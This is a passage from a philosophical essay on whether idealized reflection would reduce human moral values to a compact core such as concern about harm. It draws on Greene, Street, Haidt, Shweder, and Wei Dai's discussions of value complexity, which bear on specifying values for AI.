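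Joshua Greene reaches a similar conclusion from his dual-process model. He argues that automatic reactions work well in situations that genes, culture or personal experience have prepared people for. In unfamiliar situations they are very unlikely to be right, so people should reason instead. Greene counts disputes between groups as unfamiliar, since each side's intuitions developed for life among its own members. In his 2013 book *Moral Tribes*, he recommends settling such disputes by asking what would make people happiest, counting everyone equally.

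Greene also uses experiments to discredit some intuitions. When he and his colleagues asked people about the man on the footbridge, about a third approved of pushing him by hand, but about six in ten approved of dropping him through a trapdoor by pressing a switch. Greene thinks it cannot matter morally whether the killer uses muscular force, so he concludes that the reaction to pushing is unreliable. The philosopher Selim Berker objected in 2009 that the experiments add little to this argument. They show that people respond to muscular force, but the claim that muscular force is morally irrelevant is itself a moral intuition, and Greene's argument depends on it.

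*Against Reflective Equilibrium?*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, considers whether Greene's argument is a reason to reject Rawls's method, which starts from the kind of intuitions Greene distrusts. The notes extend the argument from judgments about particular cases to debatable moral principles. The extended argument is harder for utilitarians to use, because the principle that only welfare matters is as debatable as any in ethics.

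If the debunkers succeed, the kind of reflection they recommend would replace the process that harm theorists describe, even if harm monism is entirely correct about present judgments. The dyadic template responds to an agent who intends damage, so it treats arsenic from a mining company as a wrong and arsenic from the rock as a misfortune. For a utilitarian, the poisoned townspeople matter equally in both cases. Greene and Singer would therefore keep the concern for the patient, but they would not treat as morally basic the agent or the intention, which are two of the three elements that make an act fit the template.

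### Where concern about harm came from

The obvious reply to selective debunking is that concern about harm evolved too. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection has influenced all human evaluation. She lists beliefs that selection would favour, including that people owe more to their own children than to strangers and that deliberate harm is a reason to shun or punish whoever did it. The second belief is very close to the dyadic template.

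Street poses a dilemma for moral realists, who think that there are moral truths independent of what anyone values. If realists say that evolution shaped our values in ways unrelated to those truths, then having true moral beliefs would be a matter of luck. If they say that evolution favoured ancestors who perceived the moral truth, Street thinks they are giving a poor scientific explanation, because ancestors who cared for their children left more descendants whether or not caring for children is good. She concludes that there are no such independent truths.

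De Lazari-Radek and Singer wrote partly in answer to Street, and their example of impartial concern for strangers is well chosen, since natural selection cannot easily explain it. But Kahane pointed out in 2014 that Sidgwick's principle requires only that people promote everyone's good equally, without specifying what anyone's good consists of. Most people would start with the absence of pain, but evolution can easily explain the belief that pain is bad, because creatures that did not mind pain would have died young. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer apply their third test consistently, they may be left with a principle of promoting everyone's good equally and no account of what that good is.

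In their 2014 book *The Point of View of the Universe*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that people do not need to infer that pain is bad, because they know it directly from what pain is like. Evolution explains why burns hurt, but on this view that explanation gives no reason to doubt that the pain is bad. This is the utilitarians' best answer, and it does seem easier to doubt that incest is wrong than to doubt, during a toothache, that the toothache is bad. However, the experience shows at most that one's own pain is bad for oneself. Utilitarians would also need to explain why this experience counts as evidence when an equally direct sense that a shrine is holy does not.

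How much debunking can discredit our values therefore depends on whether there are moral truths that those values could fail to match. According to a comment on Wei Dai's 2010 post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, moral realism goes well with simple values and anti-realism with complex ones. If value is a fundamental feature of the world, Occam's razor favours a simple account of it, as it does in physics, whereas value that depends on what humans are like can be as complicated as they are. For realists such as de Lazari-Radek and Singer, it is a serious problem if a value came from a process that doesn't track moral truth. For an anti-realist like Street, a value's origin cannot make it false, so learning the history of a taboo doesn't by itself discredit it.

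An anti-realist might still give up a value after learning its history. A man who learns that he despises a neighbouring people because of government propaganda may want to stop. But his reason is that he objects to having his attitudes shaped that way, and other people may not mind. Many believers are not embarrassed that they learned reverence from their parents.

### Plural goods

Pluralists can also argue that the goods behind loyalty and purity are real. In a 1993 paper, Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt argued that people know several moral goods by intuition. Shweder has developed this into a position he calls universalism without uniformity. In his view, the goods are objective, but they are many and they conflict, so no society can have all of them in full, and each way of life is a selection from the same goods. For example, a society that gives individuals a great deal of freedom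 will have less of the dignity that comes from a settled place in a family.

If Shweder is right, a person who reflected well would come to appreciate more goods than her upbringing taught her. Something like this happened to Haidt, who describes in *The Righteous Mind* the three months he spent in Bhubaneswar, the city Shweder had studied. At first the treatment of women and servants shocked him, as when he dined with men whose wives served them in silence. As he came to like his hosts, he began to understand a morality in which the family is the basic unit and the duties of a role come first, and to feel some of its attraction. This is one man's testimony, and he may just have grown fond of people who were kind to him. But he had more experience, facts and time than participants in experiments on reflection, and he came to recognize more moral concerns than he had before.

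Haidt also defends the binding foundations as useful. He cites the anthropologist Richard Sosis, who studied communes founded in the United States in the nineteenth century. After twenty years, 6% of the secular communes were still operating, compared with 39% of the religious ones. Among the religious communes, those that demanded more sacrifices of their members, such as giving up alcohol or particular clothes, lasted longer.

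A utilitarian can accept all of this. If shared rituals help people cooperate, they are worth keeping as a means to welfare, and the same goes for loyalty and purity. Haidt himself recommends something close to utilitarianism for making laws in Western democracies, as long as lawmakers understand how much people need to belong to groups. Shweder's claim does conflict with a compact core, because he thinks the goods of community and divinity matter apart from their effects on welfare. The main evidence for his claim is that thoughtful people in many societies find these goods compelling, but debunkers would say that evolution and upbringing also explain why they do.

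### A scroll in the rubbish

Idealized reflection can mean correcting factual mistakes, making one's views coherent, or discarding views with disreputable origins. These processes can affect the same judgment differently, especially a judgment about harm to something sacred.

Jewish communities bury Torah scrolls that are too worn to use. Suppose a synagogue caretaker throws one in the rubbish to save himself the trouble, and only Ruth, a member of the congregation, ever finds out. She thinks he did something wrong, and when someone asks her whom he hurt, she says he wounded something holy.

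If Ruth corrects only her factual mistakes, the result depends on what she meant. She may have meant that God feels pain at the insult. In Muehlhauser and Helm's example of correcting a belief of this kind, Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah, and their desires may converge to some degree when both learn that neither exists. If Ruth's God did not exist either, and his pain had been her only reason, she would stop condemning the caretaker. But she may have meant that the scroll deserves honour because generations of Jews copied it and risked their lives for it, and no fact about God would make that untrue.

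*Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* points out that Yudkowsky's extrapolation would replace people's mistaken beliefs but treat their values with much more respect. "The scroll is holy" could be either a belief or a value. Anyone extrapolating Ruth's wishes would have to decide whether it was a mistaken description of an object or an expression of what she cares about, and that decision would largely determine the outcome.

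If harm monists are right, Ruth's sense that the scroll deserves honour for its own sake should fade once she no longer thinks anyone suffers. But she might find another victim, such as her ancestors or the congregation, and then that belief would have to be corrected too.

Making her views coherent, as in reflective equilibrium, could weaken or strengthen Ruth's conviction about the scroll. She might notice that she also believes an act without a victim cannot be wrong, and that she would throw away a worn-out novel without hesitation. Or she might notice that she thinks people should tend a grave nobody visits and keep promises to the dead, so the scroll fits a pattern she already accepts. Coherence favours whichever conviction was firmer to start with, which is an improvement only if people's firmer convictions tend to be their better ones.

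A long list of principles is consistent if it settles which one takes priority when they conflict, so making values more coherent need not make them simpler. Keeping only one principle would rule out conflicts between principles, but a person can also resolve a conflict by adding an exception.

*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* identifies another difficulty. A person who is reflecting stops when she no longer wants to change anything, and nothing outside her moral views tells her when to stop, so a mistake at the beginning can lead her to a stable but wrong conclusion. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a related worry about the view that the endpoint of reflection is correct by definition. On that view, someone could go in any direction, even to the conclusion that the world should contain as many bricks as possible, and make that direction right by persisting.

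To debunk Ruth's judgment, someone would have to tell her that reverence for objects arose because it held groups together, and that she would feel it whether or not scrolls were holy. This should worry her if she believes she has detected a holiness that exists apart from human attitudes, but if she regards honouring the scroll as her own commitment, she can accept the history and keep honouring it.

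| Kind of reflection | Ruth stops condemning the caretaker if | She continues if |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting facts | Her only reason was that God or the congregation suffers, and neither does | She thinks the scroll deserves honour even if nobody suffers |
| Seeking coherence | She is surer that every wrong has a victim than that the caretaker did wrong | She is surer of the caretaker's wrong, or it fits with her views about graves and promises |
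| Debunking origins | She thinks she has detected an independent holiness, and has no other support for it | She regards the scroll's importance as her own commitment, or accepts the same kind of origin for her concern about pain |

### Dai's challenge

Most of these difficulties came up in an online discussion that Wei Dai opened in July 2011. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are complex because evolution gave people many separate drives. Dai agreed that people's apparent values are complex, but he drew on a series of posts by the blogger Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, that distinguished what people value from what they merely do. Dai argued that if a person's real values are the ones she would endorse in reflective equilibrium, most of her apparent values might be "mere behavior" that she would discard after enough thought. Evolution would then explain the behaviour without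 settling whether her real values are simple.

Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument was meant to show that anyone who thinks their own values are simple is mistaken. Dai wanted to show that it did not prove this. He thought its defenders could now say only that such people's plans would be bad by the defenders' values. He seems to be right, because how a trait evolved does not determine whether its owner will want to keep it. Dai was not claiming that human values are simple, and he said he had doubts about reflective equilibrium too.

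One critic asked whether Dai would really discard boredom, the wish not to have an outside agent optimize him too hard, or sympathy for other people. Dai answered that he might. He suspected that his dislike of a future without boredom came from wanting to look like someone who enjoys a challenge, and he did not want to base his preferences on that. The longer he thought about sympathy, the less clear it was to him why he should keep it. In his view, people start with intuitions and need a reason to turn each one into a preference, rather than starting with a set of values and looking for reasons to remove some.

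This answer is as much of a problem for harm monists as for Yudkowsky. If reflection can remove boredom because no further reason supports it, it can remove sympathy in the same way, and concern about harm would go with it. The remaining values might be simple, but there would be no special reason to expect them to be about harm.

Another participant argued that simple values are improbable in advance, because very few of the values an agent might have are simple and human brains hold a great deal of accidental detail. He or she compared expecting that detail to reduce to a short summary with expecting all the air molecules in a room to gather in one corner. Dai replied that at least some of the detail is surely irrelevant, such as the tendency to swear in Tourette's or the exact ease with which some people become addicted to gambling. He asked for a further argument that a substantial part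 of it matters, even for people who would discard it on reflection. Someone else asked why simplicity should be rare at all, since much of mathematics is simple.

Dai's reply is the stronger one if reflection favors some values over others at all. The argument from improbability treats values as a random draw, but many people who reflect look for general principles and are pleased to find one. A third participant suggested that this preference might not survive further reflection, once people saw that Occam's razor is a guide to facts and gives no reason to prefer simple values.

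One of Dai's critics argued that even supposedly simple values are complicated. A hedonist has to decide what counts as pleasure, whether two identical copies of a happy mind count twice, whether a computer could become ten times happier by storing a larger number, and what to do if the universe is infinite. Utilitarians had made little progress on such questions in sixty years. Dai replied that if all values are complex, this does not show that human values are more complex than a pleasure maximizer's. He added that until recently utilitarians had little reason to make their theory so exact.

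The same critic thought that reflection would not remove the complexity because many values are self-supporting. A woman who loves her children would refuse to become someone who did not, since that would be bad for the children. Someone who wants varied experiences would not choose to lose that desire and live the same day for ever. The critic thought such desires were not much more arbitrary than any version of hedonism exact enough to answer all those questions. A reply noted that many beliefs are self-supporting too, and that this is hardly a reason to keep them.

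The reply is right that self-defence does not justify a value, but self-defence matters a great deal to whether people would keep the value, which is the question here. It also protects the concerns that the debunkers want to remove. A loyal man, for example, will see abandoning loyalty as a betrayal. Holding a value sacred can even discourage people from thinking about it. In an experiment that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues reported in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between paying to save a dying boy and keeping a million dollars for the hospital. They thought worse of him if he saved the boy after long thought than if he did so at once. People who see hesitating over a value as a failure will find it hard to reflect on that value.

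Both sides thought people might diverge. A critic said that if people could rewrite their own minds, he would begin by strengthening his safeguards against simplification, while Dai would begin by weakening his. Dai agreed, and thought that people with different intuitions would diverge even if they only sat and thought. He was puzzled that Yudkowsky did not acknowledge this when writing about coherent extrapolated volition. Another participant suggested that Yudkowsky believed people in the relevant equilibrium would lead lives that were good in the rich sense he had described. Dai thought this was a reasonable prediction about Yudkowsky but a poorly supported one about everyone.

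Reflection might leave some people with a compact set of values and others with a sprawling one. The laboratory evidence does not rule this out, since reflection in those studies mostly softened judgments without reducing the number of concerns. Philosophers also remain divided after careers of thought. For anyone who starts from moral psychology, this is probably the greatest weakness of the premise that reflection would preserve a compact core. A shared harm template would give people a common starting point, but it does not include their views about how to reflect or whether simplicity is attractive.

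### What Muehlhauser and Helm infer from psychology

Muehlhauser and Helm use moral psychology to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify, but none of their evidence concerns how many moral concerns people have. They argue that people do not know why they judge as they do. Reasoning from rules, which Kant thought was rational, may often be a justification for an emotional reaction. Judgments also vary with circumstances that people do not notice, such as the smell of fresh bread, a foul-smelling spray too faint to detect consciously, or whether they feel clean.

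Some of this evidence has since weakened. In 2015 the psychologists Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the experiments on incidental disgust and found that it made moral judgments only slightly harsher, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Once they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the effect disappeared.

Even if a bad smell did make people judge more harshly, that would be a poor reason to think their values are complex. People don't want the smell of a room to affect their moral judgments, so idealized reflection should remove its influence. Hidden causes make values hard to discover, but the causes can be simple. For example, most English speakers are unaware of the rule for ordering adjectives, though it fits in a sentence.

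Counting moral foundations would not have helped Muehlhauser and Helm much either. Six concerns are few beside the hundreds of components that Yudkowsky imagined, but the trade-offs between them could take far more to describe than the concerns themselves. If the rate of exchange between each pair of concerns were constant, five numbers would fix all fifteen rates. If the rate between loyalty and fairness depends on whose loyalty is at stake, what that person promised and who else knows, there is no obvious limit to the length of the description. Whether monists or pluralists are right about foundations therefore matters less to the complexity of value than it seems to.

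Muehlhauser and Helm argue against simple moral theories by appealing to readers' reactions. They imagine a genie that will enforce any moral theory completely literally throughout the universe. If its only goal were to minimize human suffering, it could painlessly kill everyone. Harm monists should take the example seriously because caring only about harm comes close to this goal. They can answer that killing people harms them, even if it is painless. But then harm includes losing something good, so a description of harm has to say which things are good to have.

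These reactions are evidence about what people value now. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend that an AI follow the values people would have after reflection, which they suggest may be simpler and more consistent than their current ones. They base this partly on neuroscience. The brain has a habit-based system, which repeats whatever worked before, and a goal-directed system, which considers the likely results of an action. If the goal-directed system is consistent and people would endorse only that system on reflection, each person may have a consistent set of preferences that habit obscures.

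That would help a researcher extract someone's preferences, but consistent preferences can still be complex. A person could rank a million outcomes without contradiction, and the ranking could take millions of bits to write down. People also might not side with the goal-directed system. A pianist's habits may express what she cares about better than her plans do, and most people don't want to calculate the benefits of loving their children. Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledge that nobody knows which method of extrapolation to use or how far it would make people's values converge.

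### Variety and challenge

Most of what people do has little to do with condemning wrongs. They learn instruments, climb mountains, fall in love and argue about films. *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, by the philosopher Chris Heathwood, separates theories of obligation, like Ross's list of duties, from theories of what is good and bad.

Yudkowsky's essays on value are largely about what is good. According to *Rationality Reading Group*, which summarizes them, he thinks a future could be dull or pointless because its makers left out one thing that humans value, even if everything else went right. In the standard example, a mind with human pleasures but no capacity for boredom might find the best possible hour and repeat it forever. Nobody in that future would suffer or wrong anyone, so it would satisfy a goal built only on avoiding harm.

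A harm monist could reply that a life of one repeated hour harms the person living it, but since that person is content, this is true only if variety is good for people apart from how they feel. Harm would then depend on a list of things that are bad to lose, including variety, challenge and friendship, and the monist's account of morality would have to include the whole list. If harm instead means only suffering, the theory stays short but leaves these things out. It is therefore hard to hold both that little of value lies outside morality and that harm has a compact definition.

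Dai's doubts about challenge suggest one way reflection could simplify values. If people want difficulty mainly to impress others, they might lose interest in it after reflecting. This seems plausible for some feats, like running a marathon in a silly costume, and less so for someone who does crosswords alone. Several participants in his discussion resisted the idea for another reason. One thought reflection might simplify what people approve of but not what they like. Another pointed out that as long as a person has a human body, what she finds delicious will depend on the food's fat, salt, texture and temperature, the weather, and what she ate that week. Even so, "Let people eat what they enjoy" is a short rule that refers to their tastes without listing them, as Arbital allows a simple goal to do.

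The other response is to accept that people have many values and argue that most of them need few resources. In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, Dai imagines an alien with every human value and one more, an overwhelming wish to fill the universe with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Its values are more complex than a human's, but if it got its way the universe would be very uniform. Dai thought humans might be a little like this, with most of their desires easy to satisfy and only a few that would still need more resources if people had a whole galaxy's worth.

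Suppose music is worth 10 points once people have used one unit of resources on it and nothing more after that, while pleasure is worth one point for every unit. With a million units, the best plan scores 1,000,009 points, and a plan without music scores 1,000,000, less than a thousandth of one percent lower. A short list of the values that keep growing would then capture nearly everything. But this assumes that values add up, as Dai himself notes. If the value of pleasure is instead multiplied by the variety in a life, the total without variety is zero, however much pleasure there is. Most people's reaction to the endlessly repeated hour suggests that they think of variety in roughly this way.
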